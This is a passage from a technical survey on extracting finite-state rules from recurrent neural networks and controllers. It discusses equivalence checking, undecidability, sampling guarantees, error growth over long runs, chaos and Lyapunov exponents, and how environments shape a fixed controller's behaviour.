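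Van Rossem and Saxe also give a general condition for equivalence, which is that the training data contain all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. This condition is not enough without the fact about mergers. For parity the required length is 2, but an automaton could classify every sequence of up to two symbols correctly and still wrongly send 000 to its state for 1.

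The induction applies to the automaton, which the network matches only up to the threshold. Hidden states count as equal if they differ by less than 0.01 of the standard deviation of the network's representations, but that difference still affects the network's next step. The test on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols is the evidence that these differences stay harmless. A proof for the network would have to show that they never become large enough to change an output.

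### A complete description of a very short run

Some networks have an update rule that is easier to express as a formula than as a table. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) describes a network with 256 hidden units trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network represents a as cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for six values of ω, and represents b the same way. The recurrent step combines these into cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), and the final layer computes the answer from them.

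Removing any one of the six frequencies left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Removing four reduced it to 28.3 per cent, and removing all six reduced it to chance. Rangamani calls this a complete description of how the network solves the task. By the stricter standard for complete extraction, it is a close approximation, because the formulas fit the final hidden state with relative errors of up to 1.7 per cent.

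The input is always three symbols long (two numbers and an equals sign), so the errors can't build up over many steps. The same description would be weaker evidence about a network that had to add thousands of numbers in a row.

### LEXPOP: extracting a controller to replace the network

Hudák and colleagues' system, LEXPOP, trains a recurrent network by trial and error in a simulated POMDP and records more than a million steps of the network's behaviour. It then uses one of two methods to build a finite-state controller that chooses similar actions.

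The first method, an existing algorithm called Alergia, arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch for as long as their observations and actions are the same. It then merges pairs of nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the actions that followed them. The remaining nodes serve as memory states, and the recorded frequencies supply the probabilities of actions and memory changes. This resembles what training did in the parity network, except that here a test on finite data decides which nodes belong together. With unlimited data, Alergia would recover the finite-state controller behind the network's behaviour, if one exists.

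The second method trains another neural network, called SIG, to imitate the first. Its memory has to pass through a layer that selects one of a fixed number of memory states. Choosing a state at random is a sudden jump, and training needs outputs that change smoothly with the weights. SIG therefore replaces the choice with

y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

Here p lists the scores of the memory states, g is random noise from a particular distribution, and softmax turns the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. When τ is large, y spreads over several states. As τ falls towards 0, y approaches a random choice of a single state with the intended probabilities. Training gradually lowers τ. After training, the program runs SIG once for every combination of memory state and observation and records the results in a table.

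SIG fixes the number of memory states in advance, and the experiments on single environments used three. Rounding layers like those of Koul and colleagues can produce far more, since every combination of rounded values is a separate state. Ten units with three levels each allow 59,049 combinations. Unlike Alergia, SIG is not guaranteed to converge.

The next table compares the networks and the extracted controllers with SAYNT, a conventional solver that works directly from the model of the environment. The first four rows show expected total reward, and the last three show the probability of reaching a target. Higher is better in every row. The LEXPOP figures are averages over the middle half of ten training runs.

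| Test problem | SAYNT | Network | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

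On network-3-8-20, extraction with SIG loses 0.34, but the three-state controller still does much better than the conventional solver. On rocks-16 the solver does clearly better, but extraction is not the reason, because the network was already far behind and SIG lost only a further 0.53.

The figures in the network column are estimates from simulations that stop after about 600 steps and count unfinished runs as failures. The figures for the extracted controllers are calculated without a step limit, so the two sets of figures measure slightly different things.

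For drone-2-8-1, the proved value of 0.58 applies only to the extracted controller. It does not bound the network's probability of reaching the target, which was estimated at 0.61 from simulations. Similar values also do not show that two controllers act alike, because each could reach the target about 60 per cent of the time and fail in different situations. Hudák and colleagues compare overall performance and do not report how often the extracted controller and the network choose the same action. This matters little if the extracted controller replaces the network, as they intend.

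The recorded data have another small mismatch. During training, the network may choose illegal actions, which the simulator silently replaces with random legal ones. For extraction, Hudák and colleagues removed illegal actions from the network's choices. They report that this slightly changed performance but made extraction more stable.

### Agreement in statistics

When a network behaves randomly, comparing it step by step with another random machine makes little sense, so researchers compare frequencies instead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which move between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The networks' only input was fresh random noise at every step.

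The networks reproduced how often each symbol appears, how often one symbol follows another and how often the output changes. The distance between matched sets of output sequences also indicated a close fit. This statistical agreement does not establish whether rarer or longer patterns match too.

Torre and colleagues found that, without noise, each network settled to a single resting point from every starting state they tried. With noise, its hidden state circulated along closed orbits, moving slowly through some regions and quickly between them. Each slow region favoured a different output, and a small group of units triggered the moves between regions. Someone who studied the update rule with zero input would predict that the network comes to rest, which is correct for that input but badly wrong for the noisy conditions in which the network operates.

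### Sokoban: a partial extraction

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error on 10-by-10 grids. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number per grid square. The network updates these channels in three layers and goes through all three layers three times before each move.

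In 59 of the channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, activity represents planned moves. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the network plans to push a box to the right from that square. Other channels represent the positions of objects or the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 channels.

The plan grows one square at a time. The network first activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, then copy the activity to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot go straight. Walls contribute negative activity, which the same kernels pass back along a path. This erases the path's last few moves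 and allows another route to develop. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased these channels' memory at every step, so that the network had to rebuild the contents from the latest observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are 59 path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them to match the size of the other group, which reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

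In a second test, the researchers changed the activity in particular channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked in 98.9 and 99.7 per cent of cases for the two groups of channels that represent the next move, and in 86.3 per cent for the channels that represent planned box moves. It worked in only 53.2 per cent for the channels that represent planned player moves, partly because those channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

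Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels let the network store a second push from a square that another box has to cross first. Both kinds of channel predict moves in a plan that the network may still revise, and neither predicts what happens after the level ends.

The description also leaves out part of the update rule. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the moves that followed. For the box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66.4 per cent. They regard this as a lower bound, because their method could not represent plans that the network evaluated and discarded. They also cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change in the shape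 of an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

Even so, the partial description explains why the network usually takes the shortest path. Short paths usually connect first, and the network favours a path that connects early rather than comparing lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues set up its memory with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

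The description also suggested a way to help the network solve larger levels. On large grids, activity fades as a path grows, and the plan fails to spread beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by a constant slows the fading. In the main text, Taufeeque and colleagues report that a factor of 1.4 allows the network to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. Their appendix instead gives the factor as 1.2, and shows that with 1.4 the plan for such a level gets stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changes chaotically from step to step.

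The researchers could tell from the kernels which weights to change and in which direction, but they could not predict which factor would work over a long run and had to try several. The larger grids also required a different final stage, because the original accepts only 10 by 10 squares. The replacement, a much simpler formula, gave the same move as the original in 77.9 per cent of cases.

All these tests used a finite sample of levels and moves. They support the description of the main mechanism, and a similar structure appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts. The tests do not provide a rule that could replace the network and reproduce its moves.

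### Checking whether a rule and a network are equal

No program can determine, for every network with exact numbers, whether an extracted automaton always gives the same outputs as the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that this question is undecidable for networks that have a single hidden layer of ReLU units and assign a number to every string, when they are compared with finite automata that have weights or probabilities.

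The two-counter machines of the previous section give a simple proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given recurrent network is equal to a given automaton, even if the automaton has only one state. A recurrent network can simulate a two-counter program by storing the line number and the counters in its hidden state, and it can output 1 on the STOP line and 0 on every other line. The program never stops exactly when this network is equal to a one-state automaton that always outputs 0, so an algorithm for checking equality would solve the halting problem.

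As with the halting problem, a search can always confirm one of the two answers, because trying every input sequence in turn will eventually reveal any disagreement between the network and the automaton. Finite precision again makes the question decidable in principle, though often not in practice.

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee replaces equality with a weaker claim that random sampling can support. Suppose we draw m input sequences independently from some distribution, and the automaton and the network agree on all of them. If they actually disagreed on more than a fraction ε of sequences from that distribution, the chance of m agreements in a row would be at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take

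m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this requires 4,606 sequences. If the two agree on all of them, we can be 99 per cent confident that they disagree on at most one sequence in a thousand. The sequences must not have been used in the extraction.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, combined sampling of this kind with L*. L* proposes one automaton after another, so the risk that a bad one passes by luck accumulates. A standard remedy is to test the i-th proposal on (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) sequences. The chance that a bad automaton passes is then at most δ/2 for the first proposal, δ/4 for the second and so on, for a total of at most δ.

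The guarantee puts a numerical bound on the two machines' disagreement on untested sequences, which agreement on a test set alone does not provide. It requires no knowledge of the network's internal workings and holds even where exact equality is undecidable. For a controller, each sample should be a whole run in its environment, because a bound on single steps would not show how disagreements accumulate during a run.

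The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, including its run lengths. For the network that raises an alarm at step 29, the one-state machine agrees with the network on every run of up to 28 steps. A million sampled runs of 28 steps would justify a very small ε, but the machine would still be wrong on every run of 29 steps.

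## How small errors in an extracted rule grow over many steps

Random sampling can show how often an extracted rule departs from a network on runs of a given length. To predict longer runs, we also need to know whether each step of the closed loop shrinks or magnifies a small error.

### A bound for any number of steps

Let xₜ be the joint state (hidden state and environment together) when the network controls the loop, and yₜ the joint state when the extracted rule does. Let F be one step of the loop with the network, and F′ one step with the extracted rule. Suppose that, from any state, F and F′ give results at most e apart, and that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after one step of F.

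The error at step t is dₜ = |yₜ − xₜ|. Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds a new error of at most e:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ |F′(yₜ) − F(yₜ)| + |F(yₜ) − F(xₜ)| ≤ e + L dₜ

If both runs start from the same state, the error is at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps it is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is eT. If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the run is. The table shows when the bound passes 0.1.

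| L | Steps if e = 10⁻⁶ | Steps if e = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never (stays below 10⁻⁵) | never (stays below 10⁻⁸) |
| 1 | about 100,000 | about 100 million |
| 1.1 | 97 | 170 |
| 2 | 17 | 27 |

Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. Making the extracted rule's error per step a thousand times smaller makes the predictable period a thousand times longer if L is 1, but adds only 73 steps if L is 1.1.

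L describes the whole loop, so it can't be determined from the controller alone. A controller whose hidden state settles quickly may still be balancing a pole that magnifies every error. L is also the greatest stretching anywhere, and a run may never visit the places where it occurs, so the true error is often much smaller than the bound.

A small, permanent error can change the answer to a yes-or-no question. Take the network from the previous section with hₜ₊₁ = 0.9hₜ + 0.1, and suppose extraction gives 0.100001 as the constant. The resulting error in h never exceeds 10⁻⁵, and both versions pass 0.95 at step 29. But the original network's h approaches 1 without exceeding it, while the extracted version's h passes 1 at step 110. If the alarm threshold were exactly 1, only the extracted version would raise the alarm.

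### Tables that are right 99.9 per cent of the time

A table of discrete actions is either right or wrong at each step. If it agrees with the network 99.9 per cent of the time and disagreements are independent, the chance of no disagreement in 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require agreement on about 99.999 per cent of steps.

Disagreements are rarely independent. The faulty corridor table from the first section, which has the robot stop at the left-hand wall, disagrees with the original once in every 1,000-step cycle, so it never completes a cycle without a disagreement. At the other extreme, a table might disagree at every step of one run in a thousand and never in the others. Both tables would have 99.9 per cent fidelity, but the second would also have a 99.9 per cent chance of completing a run without a disagreement.

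The harm done by a disagreement depends on what happens afterwards. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this for controllers that learn to copy an expert's recorded actions. Here the network is the expert and the extracted rule is the copy. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the chance of a mistake is at most Tε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps by taking the copy into states that the records don't cover.

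Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that costs can really grow this fast, and cite a formula by Kääriäinen for one such case. The parity task from the previous section gives the same formula. If a copy wrongly switches state with probability ε at each step, its answers stay wrong until another mistake puts them right. The expected number of wrong answers is

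T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

Suppose a copy of a two-state controller starts in the correct state and has an independent probability ε of making a mistaken switch at each step. After a mistake, it stays in the wrong state until another mistake corrects it. For ε = 0.001, the copy makes an average of only one mistaken switch per 1,000 steps, but it is expected to be in the wrong state for about 4.7 of the first 100 steps and 284 of the first 1,000.

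The extra cost grows more slowly if the expert could recover from each mistake. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the copy's extra cost is at most uTε. Here, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. For the faulty corridor table, this rate is far above 0.1 per cent, because every step is wrong once the robot is stuck at the wall.

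Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, which runs a learned copy of an expert, records what the expert would do in each state the copy reaches, adds those answers to the training data and trains the copy again. Interpretability researchers are well placed to use this method because they can query a network in any state.

### Copies with continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, so a copy is usually slightly wrong at every step. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) consider loops in which the effects of errors fade. If two runs from the same start differ in their actions by at most e at every step, their states never differ by more than Ce/(1 − ρ), where C and ρ are constants of the loop and ρ is below 1. This resembles the earlier bound for L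 below 1, but it requires the copy's actions to stay accurate along the copy's own run, and recorded data can be used to check them only along the expert's run.

Suppose, for example, that the environment halves a number x at each step and then adds the action. The expert always chooses 0, and every recorded run starts at x = 0 and stays there. A copy that chooses 0.6x matches the records perfectly, but when the copy is in control, any nonzero x grows by 10 per cent at each step. A disturbance of 10⁻⁶ passes 0.1 after 121 steps, while under the expert it would halve at each step.

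Better learning algorithms cannot always prevent this growth in error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied algorithms that learn only from the expert's runs, without access to the environment's rule, and produce a smooth, deterministic copy. They proved that for some experts and environments in which disturbances die away, the copy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two expert-environment pairs that no algorithm can reliably distinguish from the data. Any copy that imitates well forms an unstable feedback loop with at least one of the two environments.

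The theorem does not cover a researcher who can read the network's weights or query it away from its usual path. Zhang and colleagues proved that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can keep the copy's error from growing exponentially, because the records then include states near the expert's path. In the example, a single record at x = 0.01 would show the expert choosing 0 where the copy chooses 0.006.

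Training a recurrent network step by step can produce a similar gap. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) compares two identical networks, one trained in a closed loop and one in an open loop, where the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Both improved at first, but the open-loop network's error in closed-loop tests then rose to a sharp peak.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained controllers

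The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average rate at which nearby runs separate. For a very small starting distance d₀ and a long run,

λ ≈ (1/t) ln(dₜ/d₀)

Each step multiplies a small error by exp(λ) on average, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Nearby runs separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. If λ is positive and the runs stay within a bounded region, the behaviour is called chaos. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which any single step can multiply an error.

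*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the time after which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. This is a rule of thumb, because an error grows by a factor of only about 2.7 in that time. An error of 10⁻⁶, for example, takes about 11.5 Lyapunov times to reach 0.1.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for controllers trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They trained each algorithm three times on each of seven simulated tasks, then followed small perturbations for 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting states.

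SAC and TD3 had negative exponents in the three simple tasks, which involve moving a point to a target and balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart. Dreamer V3 was weakly chaotic even in these tasks. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion when controlling a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah". The controllers caused the chaos, since the exponent was zero in every task when the controller took no action.

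Young and Pugeault also trained a version of Dreamer V3 with a penalty for disagreement among its predictions of the future. The table gives the exponents for both versions and how many steps an error of 10⁻⁶ would take to reach 0.1 at each version's average rate.

| Task | λ, standard | Steps | λ, with penalty | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | 353 | −0.0275 | never |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 462 | 0.0231 | 498 |
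| Cart-pole, swing up | 0.0149 | 773 | 0.0235 | 490 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 68 | 0.0654 | 176 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 71 | 0.1405 | 82 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 86 | 0.1106 | 104 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 342 | 0.0283 | 407 |

The penalty lowered the exponent in six tasks and raised it in one. In the walking task, predictions of the state would still fail within the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run.

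A controller can perform well on average and still behave chaotically. The standard Dreamer V3 controller scored 973 out of 1,000 at standing, the task where its exponent was highest. But chaos can also make performance less consistent. When a SAC controller was tested on walking, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made runs diverge after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably.

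Other trained controllers are not chaotic. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent networks on mazes and simple video games. Once a network had adapted to a level, its hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance. Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps were mostly negative, while those of untrained networks with random weights were positive. The result may not carry over to continuous walking, because these networks solved the same level repeatedly and the environment reset after each attempt, which helps bring separate runs back together.

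Errors also grow unevenly within a run. *UF-RNN* (2025) reports that the exponents for a door-opening robot controller's predictions peaked at points where the task could continue in different ways, such as grasping the doorknob. A small extraction error at such a point can matter far more than the same error elsewhere.

Small errors can grow even when the extracted rule is exact, because computers round numbers. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied language models with published weights and a fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Jones averaged these lists, weighted by the probabilities, and fed the result back in as the next input. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated a short text (periodic) or behaved chaotically.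 Jones then reran the smallest model's loops, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which affects rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones.

Jones's results also suggest caution about exponents from short runs. In a random sample of settings that a shorter test had classed as chaotic, 74 per cent still met the test for chaos after 100,000 steps.

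### Bad runs that never end

Nearby runs that converge are easier to predict, but they may converge on bad behaviour. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for runs that converge on bad behaviour in two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared deep networks with small networks and short formulas that imitate them.

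Imitating the deep network's actions was not enough for a formula to perform well. One pendulum formula fitted only to recorded actions scored −1,061 on average, compared with −149 for the network. Cyranka and colleagues then adjusted the formulas to improve their scores directly. The next table shows results in the simulator used for training, where 0 is the best possible score.

| Pendulum controller | Average score, 200 steps | Worst run found, 1,000 steps |
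|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −426.4 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | −157 | −926.8 |
| Formula from an earlier paper | −150 | −873.8 |
| New formula (two versions) | −165 and −207 | −9,869.6 |

The average scores are similar, but the worst scores differ. A pendulum that hangs straight down without moving loses π² points per step, or 9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. Both versions of the new formula give a force of exactly 0 in that position, so a pendulum that starts there at rest stays there.

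For one version, Cyranka and colleagues also proved that the pendulum has a periodic orbit (a run that repeats forever) that never comes close to upright. Simulation alone could not prove this, because rounding errors might create a repetition that the exact system lacks. The proof starts with an approximate orbit, a list of states in which each leads almost exactly to the next and the last leads back to the first. It then uses a correction step that adjusts the whole list at once and leaves only exact orbits unchanged.

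Suppose this step moves the approximate orbit by at most Y and multiplies the distance between any two nearby lists by at most Z, with Z below 1. An exact orbit must then lie within Y/(1 − Z) of the approximate one. For example, if Y = 10⁻¹⁰ and Z = 0.5, it lies within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The computer checks both bounds with interval arithmetic, which accounts for rounding by replacing each number with a range certain to contain it.

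Following a long run with interval arithmetic is harder, because the ranges usually widen at every step. One 1,000-step run required at least 163 bits of precision per number, compared with 53 in the usual floating-point format. The ranges grew so wide for the deep network on the cart-pole task that Cyranka and colleagues could not prove the scores of its long bad runs. They did prove that the network has periodic orbits, but these are only small oscillations.

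Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more bad runs. Their evidence comes from two tasks, but it suggests that a short formula extracted from a network may match the network's average score and still have permanent failures that the network lacks.

An approximate rule can still help prove facts about the original system. In *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2026), a learned model produced a candidate periodic orbit for the Mackey–Glass equation, in which change depends on an earlier state. A computer-assisted proof then showed that the exact equation has a periodic orbit near the candidate, with a period between 46.710 and 46.752. Similar proofs work in chaotic systems. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (2025) gives a method for both stable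 and unstable orbits and applies it to orbits of up to 80 steps.

### Chaos and undecidability

Chaos limits prediction when we know the state or the rule imperfectly. A simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts every digit one place to the left and discards the digit that crosses the binary point. If we know only the first 30 binary digits of the starting number, we know nothing about its value after 30 steps.

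If we know the starting number exactly, the uncertainty disappears. The rule takes 1/3 to 2/3 and then back to 1/3, forever. It takes any fraction with denominator q only to fractions with that denominator, so the run must eventually repeat. We can therefore work out when the run enters a given interval, even though the rule is chaotic.

Long-run behaviour can be undecidable even when the rule is known exactly. Cris Moore designed an example in 1990, which Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes as a pinball machine. A ball enters a box from the bottom and bounces off fixed bumpers. The digits of its starting position store the tape of a Turing machine, much as hidden values do in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. Some curved bumpers shift the digits one way and others shift them back, so the ball's movements reproduce the machine's reading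 and writing. The ball leaves the box if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every arrangement of bumpers and every exactly specified starting position, whether the ball will ever leave.

Extra precision can offset the error growth from chaos over a fixed number of steps. At the Lyapunov exponent for Dreamer V3's walking controller, a prediction loses about 0.23 binary digits of accuracy per step, so predicting 1,000 steps would take about 233 extra digits. A computer can easily handle that if we know the simulator's rule and the starting state exactly. We can also calculate any fixed number of bounces in Moore's pinball machine, but no amount of precision gives a general method for deciding whether the ball ever leaves.

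Strong chaos can prevent a system from reliably acting as a general-purpose computer. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) proved that Axiom A systems, a class that includes the most uniformly chaotic ones, cannot robustly simulate a universal Turing machine. A simulation is robust if it still works after a small enough change to the starting point.

Systems that preserve area within a finite region can't robustly simulate a universal machine either. Such a machine can count upwards without end, so the system would need a separate region for each number and would have to map each region into the next. Because the system preserves area, every region must be at least as large as the first, and infinitely many such regions don't fit into a finite area. Cotler and Rezchikov constructed a smooth map of a disc, modelled on Moore's work, that robustly simulates a universal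 machine, but it is neither area-preserving nor Axiom A.

Like the networks in earlier sections, these examples need unlimited precision, so Moore's result does not apply directly to a physical pinball machine. But chaos can still make the ball's path unpredictable after a few bounces.

### What stays predictable in a chaotic loop

The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic. If x starts between 0 and 1, an error of 10⁻⁶ typically grows to the size of that whole range in about 20 steps. But x never leaves the range, because 4x(1 − x) is also between 0 and 1. The same kind of bound holds in Jones's language-model loops. Each new input is a weighted average of the vectors that represent tokens, so it always lies in the region those vectors enclose, even when the text is chaotic.

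Long-run averages can be predictable too. For almost every starting value, the share of time that x spends below a number c is (2/π) arcsin √c. For example, x is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time, although we can't say at which distant steps. These shares describe how often runs visit each part of the attractor, the set of states that runs approach and then keep moving through. Exceptional starting values include exactly 0.75, from which x never changes.

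Averages computed from an extracted rule may still be wrong for the network. Jones found chaotic settings right next to settings in which the loop repeats a fixed text, so a tiny error in the rule can change the type of behaviour as well as the path. An average also cannot rule out a rare collision.

A bound can still hold despite errors in the rule if it leaves some margin. With 3.9 in place of 4, the rule is still chaotic, and every x between 0.05 and 0.98 leads to a value between 0.076 and 0.975. Any rule whose results differ from these by less than 0.005 therefore also keeps x between 0.05 and 0.98 for ever. The two rules may produce completely different values after a few dozen steps, but the bound holds for both because it only requires the error in each single step to be small.

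## Why the same controller behaves differently in different environments

A researcher who knows a controller's transition function exactly will still make wrong predictions if they assume the wrong environment. The one-bit robot shows how much behaviour can differ between environments. In each of the three environments below, it follows the same four-entry table and starts in cell 2 with its memory set to right.

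| Place | Entries it uses | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor of five cells | All four | Patrols, repeating every 8 steps |
| Ring of five cells without walls | "Right, clear" only | Circles for ever, repeating every 5 steps |
| Corridor of five cells with a right-hand wall that the sensor misses | "Right, clear" only | Reaches cell 5 and pushes against the wall for ever |

In the ring, cell 5 leads back to cell 1, so the sensor never detects a wall. In the third environment, the wall might be glass. The sensor reads "clear", and the robot tries to move right but stays where it is.

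In both the ring and the glass-wall environment, the controller receives the observation "clear", keeps its memory at "right" and outputs "move right" at every step. Someone with the whole table and a complete log of the controller's observations, memory and actions therefore could not tell whether the robot was circling the ring or stuck at the wall.

An error in one of the other three entries would make no difference in the ring, but it would matter once the robot was in an ordinary corridor. The same applies to recurrent networks, where the environment helps determine which hidden states can arise.

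### The transition formula

The Markov chain that a finite-state controller forms with its POMDP moves between pairs (s, n) of an environment state and a memory state. Hudák and colleagues give its transition probabilities, which in slightly different letters are

T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ δ(a | n, z) P(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s)

Two of the factors come from the controller and two from the environment:

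- δ(a | n, z) is the probability that the controller chooses action a in memory state n on observation z.
- η(n′ | n, z) is the probability that the controller's memory changes to n′.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the environment from s to s′.
- O(s) is the observation that the environment produces in state s.

A complete extraction supplies only δ and η.

For the robot, s must include the sensor's direction as well as the cell, because the observation depends on both. Suppose the floor is slippery and one move in ten fails. When the robot is in cell 3 with its sensor pointing right and "right" in memory, the observation is "clear", and the table gives probability 1 to moving right and keeping "right" in memory. The environment gives probability 0.9 to reaching cell 4 and 0.1 to staying in cell 3, so these are also the chain's transition probabilities. The robot still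 patrols, but a cycle now takes 8/0.9, or about 8.9, steps on average.

*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) uses a slightly different formula, in which the memory update also depends on the action and the observation that follows it. The division between controller and environment is the same.

A faulty sensor shows how to work out long-run behaviour from such a chain. Suppose the sensor misses the right-hand wall with probability q, independently at each step, and the floor is dry. (The formula allows only one observation per state, but Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, note that a larger set of states can encode random observations.) Let h be the average number of steps that the robot spends in cell 5 on each visit. It spends one step there in any case, and with probability q it is then back where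 it started, so

h = 1 + qh, which gives h = 1/(1 − q)

The other seven steps of the cycle are unaffected, so a cycle takes 7 + 1/(1 − q) steps on average, and the robot spends 1/(8 − 7q) of its time in cell 5.

| Chance of missing the wall | Average cycle | Share of time in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 steps | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 9 steps | 22.2% |
| 0.9 | 17 steps | 58.8% |
| 0.99 | 107 steps | 93.5% |
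| 1 | never completed | 100% in the long run |

Every row describes the same controller. The last two rows differ by only one percentage point in the sensor's error rate, but the robot always gets away eventually in one and never does in the other. A short test could easily fail to distinguish them, because a robot with q = 0.99 has a 61 per cent chance of missing the wall 50 times in a row.

### Simon's ant and Beer's coupled systems

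In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant walking across a beach. Its path is irregular, but Simon argued that the ant is simple and that the path's complexity mostly reflects the surface of the beach. Someone who knew the ant's rule perfectly would still need a map of the beach to predict where the ant would go.

Simon attributed behaviour mostly to the environment. Randall Beer's *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction* (1995) instead models agent and environment as coupled dynamical systems that are, in general, jointly responsible for what the agent does. The transition formula supports Beer's view because it multiplies the controller's probabilities by the environment's, so the resulting behaviour usually cannot be divided into a share for each. Beer also defined an agent's fit with its environment as a constraint on the coupled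 system's trajectories, and safety properties take the same form.

Beer later applied this approach to a simulated agent in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. The agent caught circular objects and avoided diamond-shaped ones, using a small nervous system produced by a genetic algorithm. Its equations were available from the start because it was a simulation, but Beer still analysed the whole system of brain, body and environment, and the interaction that produced its dynamics, as well as the neurons.

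### Scoring one controller in thousands of environments

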